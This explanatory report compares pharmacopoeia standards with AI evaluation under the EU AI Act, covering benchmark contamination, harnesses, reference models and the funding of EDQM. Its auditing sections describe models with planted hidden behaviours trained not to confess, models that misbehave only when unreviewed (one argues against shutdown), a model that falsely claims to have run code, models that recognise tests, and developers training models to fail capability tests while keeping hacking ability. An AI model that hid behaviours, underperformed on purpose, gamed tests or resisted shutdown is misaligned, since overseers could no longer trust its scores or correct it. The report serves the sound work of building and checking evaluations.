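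Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the Act classes as high-risk. The company can follow a harmonised standard on accuracy and be presumed to comply, or use its own method and prove that the result meets the law. If an authority disagrees, the standard isn't decisive in the way an official Ph. Eur. method would be, because a product can depart from the standard and still be lawful.

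| Text | Must a company follow it? | What the company gains by following it |
|---|---|---|
| Ph. Eur. monograph | Yes, though the authority may agree to another test method | Its product meets the official standard |
| Harmonised standard under the AI Act | No | A presumption that it meets the requirements covered |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | No | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but no presumption |
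| Guidance from NIST or NAAIMES, ISO/IEC standards, AILuminate | No, unless a law or contract requires it | No automatic legal benefit |

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the AI standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy and robustness, by April 2025, a deadline the committee missed. The first draft to reach public enquiry, in October 2025, was a process standard on quality management. A later standard on accuracy may not contain a general pass mark either, since the Act requires companies only to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to declare that level.

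The delay in the standards helped postpone the law itself. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. When the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, it cited the missing standards and delays in appointing national authorities. Companies had also lobbied for more time. When a law depends on test methods that don't exist yet, delays in writing them can delay the law.

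General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have separate rules that were not postponed in this way. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Until there is a harmonised standard, they can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply, but a developer that doesn't sign the code has to show this by other means. As NAAIMES notes, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid, both within the test and in the outside world. Two developers can meet this requirement with different tests.

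The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this to check a developer's compliance when the documents it has requested aren't enough, or to investigate risks from the most powerful models. It can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including the source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

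The Act doesn't specify which benchmark, harness or limit the Commission should use. If its experts found that a model solved 55% of a set of hacking puzzles and the developer had reported 35%, they would have no official method for deciding between the two figures. They would have to compare set-ups and logs with the developer, as the institutes did with GSM8K. The developer would be facing a fine, so it would have a strong reason to defend its own method.

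### A specimen monograph for an AI model

The table below is an illustration that no organisation has adopted, and all its numbers are invented. It describes a test of whether a model can solve beginners' hacking puzzles by breaking into a practice computer and finding a hidden string of characters called a flag.

| Field | Specimen text | Could it be filled today? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Ability to solve beginners' hacking puzzles with a command line. A result doesn't measure hacking ability in general. | Yes |
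| Model version | Exact version, host, numerical precision, and whether safeguards are on. | Yes for open models. For closed ones, the developer has to confirm the details. |
| Task set | Version 1.0: 50 public puzzles for practice and 150 private ones for the official test. | Partly. Puzzles exist, but experts would have to check their quality and keep the private ones out of training data. |
| Harness version | Release 1.0, identified by its code. Fixed prompts, tools, memory and sampling settings. No internet access. | Yes, though one harness may suit some models better than others. |
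| Budget | 2 million tokens per attempt. | Yes, but experts would have to check that it is enough for new models. |
| Attempts | Five per puzzle. The score is the average share of successful attempts. | Yes |
| Suitability check | Before the test, an agreed reference model must score within a stated range. | No. Institutes would first have to agree on a model and measure the range together. |
| Scorer | The model's answer must match the stored flag exactly. | Yes |
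| Treatment of cheating | Finding the flag without solving the puzzle counts as a failure. Two people review suspicious attempts and a random 5% of the others. | The rule could be written today, but reviewers may miss some cheating. |
| Limit | Not more than __% of attempts successful. | No |
| Reporting | Score with its 95% confidence interval, puzzles solved at least once, number of cheating attempts, and all settings. Logs kept for review. | Yes |

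Most of the fields that could be filled today concern how to run the test and report the score, and filling them would remove a good deal of disagreement between evaluators. Chance would have little effect on the score. If the model solved 50 of the 150 puzzles half the time and always got the same result on the rest, five attempts at each puzzle would give a score with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. A gap of 10 points between two evaluators would then almost certainly mean that one of them had not followed the method or had been given a different model.

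An exact flag makes scoring unusually easy. A monograph on whether a model gives safe advice would need human or AI markers, whose verdicts often differ. A method for testing a more dangerous skill would also be harder to publish. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute, in the network's series of articles on evaluation, argues for describing methods openly while withholding sensitive material, such as datasets on biological weapons.

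### Why nobody can fill in the limit

The limit on hacking skill is a maximum, like the limit for an impurity, because the skill could be dangerous. In the Ph. Eur., experts can base an impurity limit on the impurity's known toxicity, data from real batches and the accuracy of the test method. They could obtain only some of this evidence for the hacking test.

The method's accuracy would be the easiest to establish. Several institutes could run the specimen test on the same open model without seeing one another's results, and the spread of their scores would show how large an allowance the limit needs. When the three institutes aligned their GSM8K methods, the standard deviation between their scores fell to about 0.9 points, so a small allowance might be enough for a simple test.

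Data from existing models would be much less useful for setting a limit, because developers try to make each new model more capable than the last, while a medicine's manufacturing process is controlled so that every batch is the same. Suppose ten released models solved an average of 30% of the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The formula experts use for water content, the average plus three standard deviations, would give a limit of 54%. If the next year's models averaged 60%, most would fail, and experts would have to decide whether the models had become dangerous or the limit was out of date.

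Evidence linking AI test scores to harm is missing. Toxicologists can estimate what dose of ethylene glycol damages the kidneys, but nobody has shown at what score on beginners' hacking puzzles a model becomes useful to a serious criminal. The institutes haven't settled whether an evaluation should always start from a *risk model*, a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. Researchers could look for a link between scores and harm by comparing what people achieve with and without the model. A limit chosen before they find one would mainly reflect how cautious the people setting it were.

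The Princeton researchers point to aviation, where a system must meet reliability targets that depend on how serious a failure would be. Evaluators could adapt this approach more easily for an AI system with a single job, such as issuing refunds, because the company knows what a wrong refund costs. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for one target to cover.

### Would early standards do more harm than good?

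The strongest reason to standardise early is that an authority can't compare audits that used different methods. If one auditor reports a score of 35% for a model and another reports 55% for a competitor's, the second model may be more capable, or its auditor may have used a better harness. Developers can also choose the auditor whose method suits them. More careful reporting would reveal the differences in method, but readers still couldn't work out from the reports what each model would have scored in the other audit.

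Critics can reply that a standard written too early would make its mistakes hard to correct. Revisions to the Ph. Eur. can take 16 months to take effect. If a binding text had prescribed ARC Prize's standard harness, which has limited memory, and revisions had been as slow, official results might have understated for more than a year what models could do with better memory. The rabbit test shows that an official method can last much longer than that, even when everyone is free to use a better one.

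Developers can also train a model to a fixed test. If the test sets a minimum score, they could train the model on similar tasks until it passes, without making it better at real work. If it sets a maximum, as the specimen does, they could train the model to fail the puzzles while keeping most of its hacking ability. The suitability check wouldn't reveal this, because it tests only whether the equipment works. Keeping the tasks private makes both kinds of training harder, but a developer that knows the format can still write thousands of similar puzzles.

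These objections apply to some fields of the specimen more than others. Requiring evaluators to report the model version, budget and number of attempts would be unlikely to entrench a mistake, and it would give developers nothing to train for. A common harness and scorer carry more risk, which an expiry date could reduce by forcing experts to renew or replace each version. The objections apply most strongly to the task set and the limit. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* similarly ranks testing methods and metrics as urgently needed and ready for standardisation, but says that test datasets, and schemes for checking products against a standard, need more scientific work first.

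Better evidence on whether AI standards work would help to settle the dispute. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) points out that there is no shared method for measuring whether these standards promote innovation and trust. Lane proposes setting out the expected chain of effects in advance, from the resources that go into a standard to its final goals, and measuring each stage. For the specimen, the chain would be that experts spend time producing a published method, evaluators use it, their scores agree more closely, and buyers and authorities have better grounds for trusting those scores.

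A comparison group is essential because other things change while a standard comes into use. For example, newer models might follow instructions more consistently, which would make evaluators' scores converge even without a common method. Lane also warns that a standard can do harm, as when governments use it to keep out foreign products, so a study should look for bad effects too. If few evaluators adopted the method, researchers would need to find out whether it was unsuitable or whether evaluators hadn't heard of it.

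Randomised trials of standards can be very expensive, but it would be fairly cheap to test whether a common method brings institutes' scores closer together. Twelve institutes could test the same open model, with six chosen at random to follow the specimen and the other six using their own methods. With groups this small, the variance between scores would have to be about 80% lower in the group following the specimen for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even in a one-sided test. The common standard for bevacizumab achieved a reduction of about that size, so a trial of an equally effective AI method could easily miss the improvement. Having every institute test several models would help, as would having each one use its own method first and then the common one. The institutes would need to run the trial before the method became official, because afterwards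 few evaluators might still be using anything else.

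## What could serve as reference material for AI testing

Nobody could run the specimen hacking test as written, partly because its suitability check needs a reference model with an agreed score, and no such model is available. An analyst in a medicines laboratory would use a vial of reference standard from EDQM. AI evaluators would also need reference materials for other purposes, such as checking that a grader marks answers correctly.

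A reference material has to be homogeneous and stable enough for a stated use, and one for an assay usually needs an assigned value as well. Materials for AI testing would mostly be computer files, which are easy to keep homogeneous because every copy is the same. An evaluator can confirm this with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Files also don't degrade the way physical samples can, but an unchanged file can still become useless because AI models change, for example by learning a benchmark's answers.

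| Candidate | What it would check | Closest counterpart in a medicines laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed task set | How many tasks a model can solve | The acid in a titration, whose strength the analyst must know |
| Fixed reference model | Whether a set-up gives the expected score | A standard for assays or system suitability tests |
| Model with a planted fault | Whether an auditor can find a fault | An impurity standard |
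| Scored transcripts | Whether a grader marks correctly | The material of known water content for checking instruments |
| Common harness software | Nothing by itself, but it removes differences between set-ups | An instrument of the same design in every laboratory |

### Sealed task sets

A task set is sealed if developers can't see its questions and answers. Sealing keeps the answers out of training data, but someone still has to make sure they are right.

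This is difficult even with careful reviewers. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, and its scorer runs tests on each fix a model proposes. Three experts checked every problem before OpenAI published it in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these problems and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests called a function named get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used a different name would fail.

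That makes 82 faulty problems. Even if the 362 problems outside the audit were all sound, a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score only about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so further gains could easily come from models that had seen the answers. OpenAI found signs of this. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording for some problems. This method can prove that a model has seen a problem, but it can't prove that a model hasn't, because a model may have learned from an answer without being able to recite it.

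OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, so the faults don't always lower scores. The best model had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

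The research organisation Epoch AI runs the FrontierMath benchmark. Mathematicians wrote its problems specially for the benchmark, and most of the problems are private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. Keeping the problems private may have made the errors harder to find, because few outsiders could check the answers.

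FrontierMath wasn't fully private either, because OpenAI funded it and could see all 290 private problems in its three easier tiers, with solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI withheld the other 53 solutions so it could compare the two groups. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only 53 solutions withheld, a convincing gap would have to be about 15 percentage points. In Tier 4, the hardest tier, the model solved 55% of the problems OpenAI couldn't see and 25% of those it could, but that difference wasn't significant either. Withholding some solutions is a useful way to check whether exposure affected the scores, but the withheld set has to be large.

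A task set also stops being useful when models become too good at it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a record score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro and a later record of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, about 14 months after Tier 4's launch, which probably means 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected version. The earlier scores came from the uncorrected version, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable, but Tier 4 clearly can't rank models much stronger than Astra. By comparison, an average batch of a Ph. Eur. standard might last 15 years.

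A saturated task set can still help check a set-up. If a new evaluator ran Astra on Tier 4 and it scored only 85%, they would know something was wrong. The school maths benchmark GSM8K revealed the fault in Singapore's set-up in much the same way. But this check would miss smaller faults that a strong model can work around.

Testing AI on unsolved problems avoids leaked answers, because no answers exist yet. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language whose software checks proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. A conjecture still becomes unusable as a test once somebody publishes a proof. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the conjectures may be beyond any existing method.

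### Testing on data that nobody hands over

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme tests models on hidden data. Organisations can supply a dataset that others can't access and a task to perform on it, and receive measurements of how well leading models do. The first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and testing was due to begin in August 2026, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks and datasets.

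Models should be less likely to have been trained on AITE's data than on problems from public software projects. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. It also warns against expecting a model's results to carry over to new tasks, because AITE has so few. For example, a score on images of quantum devices is of little use to a hospital.

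Sealed tests are harder to organise when the model is secret too. If the evaluator sends questions to the developer's computers, the developer could record them. If the developer sends its model to the evaluator, it risks losing its most valuable property. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement on this problem in March with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing across organisations without giving up control of the data. The research aims to allow rigorous tests even when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. Because this work is still research, evaluators may have to rely on contracts for some time.

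NIST's AI testing centre, recently renamed CAISSI, also works with the company Scale AI. In October 2026 they released results from DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could have both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale kept the data private and had already tested about 30 models. Each additional model tested is another chance for questions to leak, so a sealed set will probably need replacement batches.

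Evaluators must also link a replacement batch of tasks to the old one by running the same, unchanged model on both. If that model scores 60% on the old tasks and 50% on the new ones, the new tasks are harder, and a later model's lower score on the new tasks doesn't show that models have become worse.

### Fixed reference models

An open model's weights, the numbers that determine how it answers, are a good candidate for the material of a reference standard because anyone can download the same file, check it and keep it indefinitely. But they lack an agreed score on a stated test, measured independently by several evaluators.

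Some evaluators already use a model this way informally. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), explains that CAIS validated its set-up for comparing models on the benchmark by reproducing the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This works even if some of the benchmark's tasks are broken, because both evaluators should get the same score on the same broken tasks. But the expected score came from the model's developer, and the developer can withdraw a closed model at any time.

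Correcting scores with a reference model is more ambitious. The calculation works better with log-odds than with percentages:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of tasks the model solves. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, higher scores are positive and lower ones negative. In an invented example, three evaluators test the same two models, and Evaluator 2 has a worse harness than Evaluator 1.

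| Evaluator | Test model | Reference model | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 45% | 35% | 0.42 |
| 3, with a harness tuned to the test model | 75% | 50% | 1.10 |

Evaluators 1 and 2 get nearly the same difference, so the effect of the harness has cancelled out. If the reference model's agreed score is 50%, which is log-odds of 0, Evaluator 2 can add 0.42 and convert the result back to a corrected score of 60%, the score Evaluator 1 measured. Evaluator 3's reference score is as expected, so the correction leaves the 75% unchanged and doesn't reveal that the harness favours the test model. The calculation fails because the two models don't respond in parallel, just as it fails for biological medicines whose curves differ in steepness.

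Correcting in percentage points would give the same answer for Evaluator 2, since adding 15 points to 45% also makes 60%. But this method fails near the top of the scale. The worse harness lowers log-odds by about 0.61, which would lower a 95% score by only 4 points, to 91%. Adding 15 points to 91% would give 106%.

The correction also adds the reference model's random error to the result. If each score came from 200 tasks, and chance affected every task independently, correcting Evaluator 2's score would raise its standard error from about 3.5 percentage points to 4.9. The correction is worthwhile if the harness has shifted the score by 15 points, but not if the shift is only two points. Repeated runs would reduce the extra error.

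There is little evidence on whether harness effects usually cancel out when models are compared. Temperature and memory handling both affected models unequally, but each comparison involved only two models. Other faults may affect models more evenly. For instance, a time limit that is slightly too short might make most models fail a similar number of extra tasks.

A proper study would run perhaps ten models through five harnesses on the same tasks. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that NIST recommends analysing benchmark results with generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical tools. Such an analysis could estimate the effect of each model, the effect of each harness and their *interaction*, which is how much more a harness helps one model than another. If the interactions were small, evaluators could use a reference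 model to correct scores. Until someone shows that they are small, evaluators would be safer using the reference model only to accept or reject a set-up.

A reference model eventually becomes too weak for new benchmarks, even though its weights don't change. If it scores 0% on one, evaluators can't use that score to check the harness, because a broken harness would also give 0%. They would then need a stronger reference model, and would need to run both models for a period.

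### Models with a planted fault

An analyst adds a known impurity to a sample to check that the method can detect it. Evaluators can similarly train a model to misbehave, then ask auditors who don't know what the fault is to find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models, all made from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and others slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

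The auditor was an AI agent that questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each choice of tools. With only ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which got the model to continue many different pieces of plain text instead of answering as an assistant, raised this to 58.0%. With a tool meant to make models more honest, the agent succeeded in 22.3% of runs, partly because models reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

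The auditor's sensitivity also depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. Averaged across tools, it found 51.3% of faults in models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. It found only 22.2% in models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. A company could therefore roughly double its auditors' measured sensitivity by testing them on easier models. Faults that arise by accident may be even harder to find, since Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate training of this kind may leave clearer traces.

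Repeating an audit helps less than these averages suggest. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five runs would find the fault 89% of the time. But the chat-only agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16 runs on one model. At a rate of one in 16, five runs would have only a 28% chance of finding the fault. Extra runs mostly find the easy faults again, just as repeated tests in one laboratory leave its offset unchanged. An earlier agent had a similar problem, in that it fixed on its first ideas. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) raised its success rate on one planted goal from 13% to 42% by running many copies in parallel and combining their findings.

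AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms well, because the agent has to make ten guesses even if it has found nothing. Auditors would also need models without a planted fault, just as the immunoglobulin test needs a negative control. A clean model is hard to find, since Llama has odd behaviors of its own, which the researchers didn't remove.

Someone also has to check that a planted fault is there. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all their Llama models showed the intended behaviour more than the original did. They also released smaller versions based on another open model, Qwen 3 14B. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 of these smaller models for use in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, and only seven showed the documented behaviour clearly enough to meet criteria set in advance. An auditor who found nothing in one of the other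 six might have been right. For a similar reason, EDQM tests donated material before adopting it.

The models will grow less useful as auditors become familiar with them. Sheshadri and colleagues published the models, the training data and descriptions of all 14 behaviours, so research groups can compare methods on the same material. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* has already used AuditBench this way. But a developer could tune an auditing tool until it found these 14 behaviours and nothing else. An official test of auditors would need new, unpublished faults each time.

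### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a tablet in an official laboratory, a model may detect signs that it is being tested and could behave differently as a result. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2's recorded reasoning on one problem referred to hidden tests that would check the new feature. This shows that a model can identify a test from the task alone, though not that it would have worked differently for a real customer. If a model behaved well only in tests, all its scores would be misleading.

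Kane and colleagues tested that case by training five small models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. One left out obvious safety warnings, for example, and another argued against being shut down. Five matching models always behaved well. The researchers then tried ten ways of getting the models to reveal the hidden behaviour, and collected 100 answers per model for each method. The faulty models' answers showed signs of it no more often than the good models' answers did.

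Brief extra training did distinguish the two models in each pair. The researchers trained both on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour but let only about 5% of the parameters change. The model that already had the behaviour in some situations learned to show it everywhere faster than its partner. The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With the same limit on parameter changes, the model reached 64% of its full-training score for that behaviour, but 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs.

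The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the fault, but still has to guess what kind of fault to look for and needs permission to train the model. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. If the method proves reliable, pairs of models like theirs could help check whether an evaluator's methods can detect faults in a model that behaves well in tests. An ordinary reference model couldn't, because it would score normally whether or not the model under test was behaving differently.

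### Scored transcripts

Evaluators could check an AI grader with scored transcripts, recordings of complete attempts with verdicts that experts have agreed on. The grader marks the recordings, and the evaluator counts its mistakes. The institutes did this on a small scale when they compared AI graders with human graders, but Keller and colleagues still list the best way to validate AI graders among the open questions for NIST's centre.

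With enough transcripts, an evaluator could also correct a pass rate. If g is the share of good answers the grader passes and b is the share of bad answers it passes, then

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − b) / (g − b)

Suppose the grader passes 95% of good answers, 20% of bad ones, and 65% of a new model's answers. The corrected rate is (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 60%. If the 20% came from only 100 bad answers, it would have a standard error of 4 percentage points, which would make the corrected rate uncertain by about 2 points.

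This assumes that the grader makes mistakes as often on new answers as on the transcripts. In the institutes' exercise, AI judges disagreed with people more often in some languages than in others, so evaluators couldn't use English transcripts to correct a score in Telugu. The grader may also make more mistakes when marking a newer model that writes more persuasively. Evaluators would have to keep adding transcripts from current models, and withdraw old ones if developers had trained graders on them.

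Agreeing on the verdicts takes a lot of work. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers review each suspicious task, and compared their judgements with AI agents' findings that a researcher had checked. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, compared with 200 in the agents' checked review. The engineers' judgements overlapped with that review in 74% of the cases where it had assigned a type of fault. The engineers were more than twice as likely to name weak tests as the main problem. An official set of transcripts should probably record how many experts supported each verdict, so that a grader doesn't lose marks for disagreeing on a case that divided the experts.

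### Common harness software

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, free software for building and running tests of AI models. Its creator, JJ Allaire, wanted governments, researchers and developers to have a common technical foundation. Inspect is now the closest thing AI testing has to a shared instrument. METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect, which it calls absolutely central to its evaluations, according to UK AISI. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, which *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes. UK AISI's *Evals* lists ready-made tests for Inspect, including programming benchmarks.

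Two evaluators who both use Inspect can still produce scores that aren't comparable, because Inspect supplies the parts for building a test but lets each evaluator choose the prompts, tools and limits. Epoch AI's instructions for FrontierMath are much more specific. A model can use at most a million tokens, and once it has used 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message. Each piece of code it runs has 30 seconds to finish, and Epoch AI lists the exact version of every mathematical library available. Evaluators who packaged a test in Inspect with this much detail would have removed most of the differences that the institutes found in their joint exercises.

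Shared software can also spread a mistake to everyone who uses it. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests, has a separate team from Inspect itself, according to Jay, its head of technology and standards. A funding proposal on Manifund describes feedback in September 2025 from Inspect Evals users, including six people at UK AISI and two at the US centre. They didn't fully trust the tests and spent time rechecking them. Some tests crashed, which was obvious, but others failed silently, for example because a tool was set up badly or because nobody noticed that a model had cheated. If every evaluator used the same faulty test, their scores would agree and all be wrong, as with an assay standard whose assigned value is too high.

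Correcting such faults changes the instrument. CAIS found several problems in Harbor, the framework it used for SWE-Bench Pro, and contributed fixes. Developers also add features to their models that an old harness doesn't support, as happened with memory on ARC-AGI-3. A frozen harness keeps scores comparable but increasingly understates what new models can do. Before replacing it, evaluators could run several reference models on both the old and new versions. If all the scores rose by a similar amount in log-odds, they could convert old results to the new scale. If one model gained far more than the others, they would have to test the old models again.

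## Who maintains the pharmacopoeia and who could maintain shared AI tests

Shared materials for AI testing need constant upkeep. Someone has to correct faulty tasks, replace leaked ones and compare each new harness with the last, and someone has to pay for the work. EDQM does the equivalent for medicines and covers nearly all the cost from its own sales.

### Where EDQM's money comes from

Article 10 of the Council of Europe's 1964 pharmacopoeia convention makes the governments that signed it responsible for the secretariat's expenses, but they now pay very little. In a draft budget, the Council of Europe (2023) forecast that EDQM would receive €89.4 million in 2025. The 39 states would contribute €2.9 million of this, or about €73,000 each on average.

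| | 2022, actual | 2025, draft budget |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions from member states | €2.9 million | €2.9 million |
| Sales and activities | €73.3 million | €84.1 million |
| Financial and other income | €0.1 million | €2.4 million |
| Total receipts | €76.3 million | €89.4 million |

The budget gives sales income as a single figure, most of which comes from publications, reference standards and certificates of suitability. EDQM's *Achievements* reports 6,310 valid certificates in 2023. EDQM issued 442 new certificates that year and revised 1,416, so here too much of its work is keeping existing material up to date.

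In 2022, EDQM received €16.9 million more than it spent, even after putting €4.5 million into an investment account. It needs some margin, because a 5% fall in sales in 2025 would cost it €4.2 million, more than all the states together pay in a year. The €10.2 million surplus planned for 2025 could absorb a fall of about 12%.

A surplus also attracts interest in spending it on other work. The Council of Europe's *Informal meeting of the GR-PBA* (2025) lists a discussion in October 2025 about whether EDQM's budget could pay for health work in the organisation's general budget. The member states approved a revised budget for 2026–2027 three weeks later. Money that EDQM spends on other health programmes can't be used for reference standards or to lower prices.

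The EU adds smaller sums for particular projects. The draft budget lists €2.3 million for 2024–2027 to support the Biological Standardisation Programme, the OMCL network and a database of standard terms. EMA's *Annual List of Grants 2025* includes €899,247 for EDQM to help strengthen medicines regulation in sub-Saharan Africa.

### Staff, laboratory and unpaid help

EDQM's *Structure* puts its staff at nearly 440. Its laboratory tests candidate reference standards, and a separate quality section decides whether to release them. EDQM keeps nearly 30,000 samples at temperatures from 5 °C to −80 °C. In 2019, it opened a second site with contingency stocks, in case a fire or other major incident stops supply from Strasbourg.

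The Council of Europe's draft budget also sets a target of having at least 99% of the reference standards available at any time, which would allow about 32 of the 3,171 to be unavailable. In 2022, EDQM had 99.8% available.

The accounts leave out much of the labour and material that the pharmacopoeia depends on. EDQM counted 955 experts who worked on the texts in 2023, all of them volunteers, and manufacturers donate materials. If each expert gave ten days a year and a day cost the expert's employer €500 (both invented figures), their time would be worth about €4.8 million, two thirds more than the states contribute in cash. EDQM also contracts outside laboratories for collaborative studies. In one such contract, EDQM supplies the samples and the protocol, and the laboratory doesn't have to develop its own method.

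### Conflicts of interest and paid access

The industry's experts help write rules that their employers must follow, and their employers pay for their time. EDQM limits industry's influence more strictly for certificates. National authorities nominate the nearly 150 assessors and inspectors, and an EDQM agreement requires assessors to declare their interests and take instructions only from EDQM or their own authority. EDQM can be stricter about certificates because authorities employ plenty of people who can assess a dossier, whereas companies alone hold much of the knowledge about how a drug is made and which impurities the process leaves.

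EDQM has a financial interest in which test methods are chosen, because it advises on the methods and sells the reference standards that some of them require. It prefers physical standards to published spectra, and only its own standards count in a dispute, so a text that requires one creates demand for it. There are good technical reasons for the preference, and the diclofenac assay shows that the experts do adopt methods that need no standard. EDQM also earns the same amount from a vial whether the customer's batch passes or fails, which protects its independence.

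Paid access to the texts is harder to defend. Manufacturers must obey the Ph. Eur., but they need a licence to read it, and so do patients and journalists who want to know what the law requires. In February 2026, EDQM took the platform for the previous edition offline, leaving its new licensed platform as the only source of the current edition. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the European Commission should have disclosed four harmonised standards, mostly on toys, because such standards form part of EU law. The case didn't concern the Ph. Eur., but the same reasoning could apply to harmonised standards under the AI Act.

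Free access would need another source of funding. If the states replaced all of EDQM's sales income, their contributions would have to rise about thirtyfold. Giving away only the texts would cost less, and EDQM could keep charging for vials, which cost money to fill and ship.

### The United States Pharmacopeia

The United States has a similar system without a treaty. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which doctors founded in 1820, is an independent non-profit organisation. Like EDQM, it relies on volunteer experts and sells both texts and reference standards. Its standards get their legal force from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the FDA enforces. Under the Act, a medicine sold under a name that appears in the USP counts as adulterated if it doesn't meet the USP's standard of strength, quality or purity, unless the label plainly states the difference.

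The Act also requires the government to tell the USP when it considers an official test inadequate, and to prescribe one itself if the USP doesn't fix the test within a reasonable time. This gives the USP a strong reason to act, and the country isn't stuck with a private body's mistake. A law that gave a non-profit's AI tests official status could include the same safeguard.

Even if two pharmacopoeias are both good, their tests may differ, which causes trouble for a company that sells in both markets. The European, Japanese and American pharmacopoeias set up the Pharmacopoeial Discussion Group to reduce these differences. In October 2023, the Indian pharmacopoeia became the first new member since the group was founded 34 years earlier, according to EDQM. By then the group had harmonised 30 of the 31 general chapters on its work programme and 48 of the 62 monographs on excipients.

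These figures are less impressive than they look, partly because the group chose what to put on the programme. They also total only 78 texts, or little more than two a year since the group began, while the Ph. Eur. alone adopted 229 new and revised texts in 2023. Harmonising a text also doesn't merge the reference standards, so a laboratory may need one vial from Strasbourg and another from the USP for the same substance.

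Harmonising is slow partly because each pharmacopoeia has to change a text that its users already follow. Agreeing on a new text before anyone publishes it, known as prospective harmonisation, should be easier. The USP and EDQM discussed this approach at a joint forum in Maryland in May 2026. AI evaluators still have fewer binding methods than the pharmacopoeias had, so they could avoid much of the work of harmonising existing texts.

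### Who would use shared AI tests

Demand for AI audits is growing faster than agreement on how to do them. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and if a developer changes auditors, its scores from one year to the next may not be comparable.

California has chosen to register auditors. A register can show who carries out audits, but it doesn't ensure that two auditors' results agree. Medicines laboratories use proficiency tests to check whether their results agree. An official set of models with planted faults could test AI auditors in the same way and would give a registry some evidence of who is competent.

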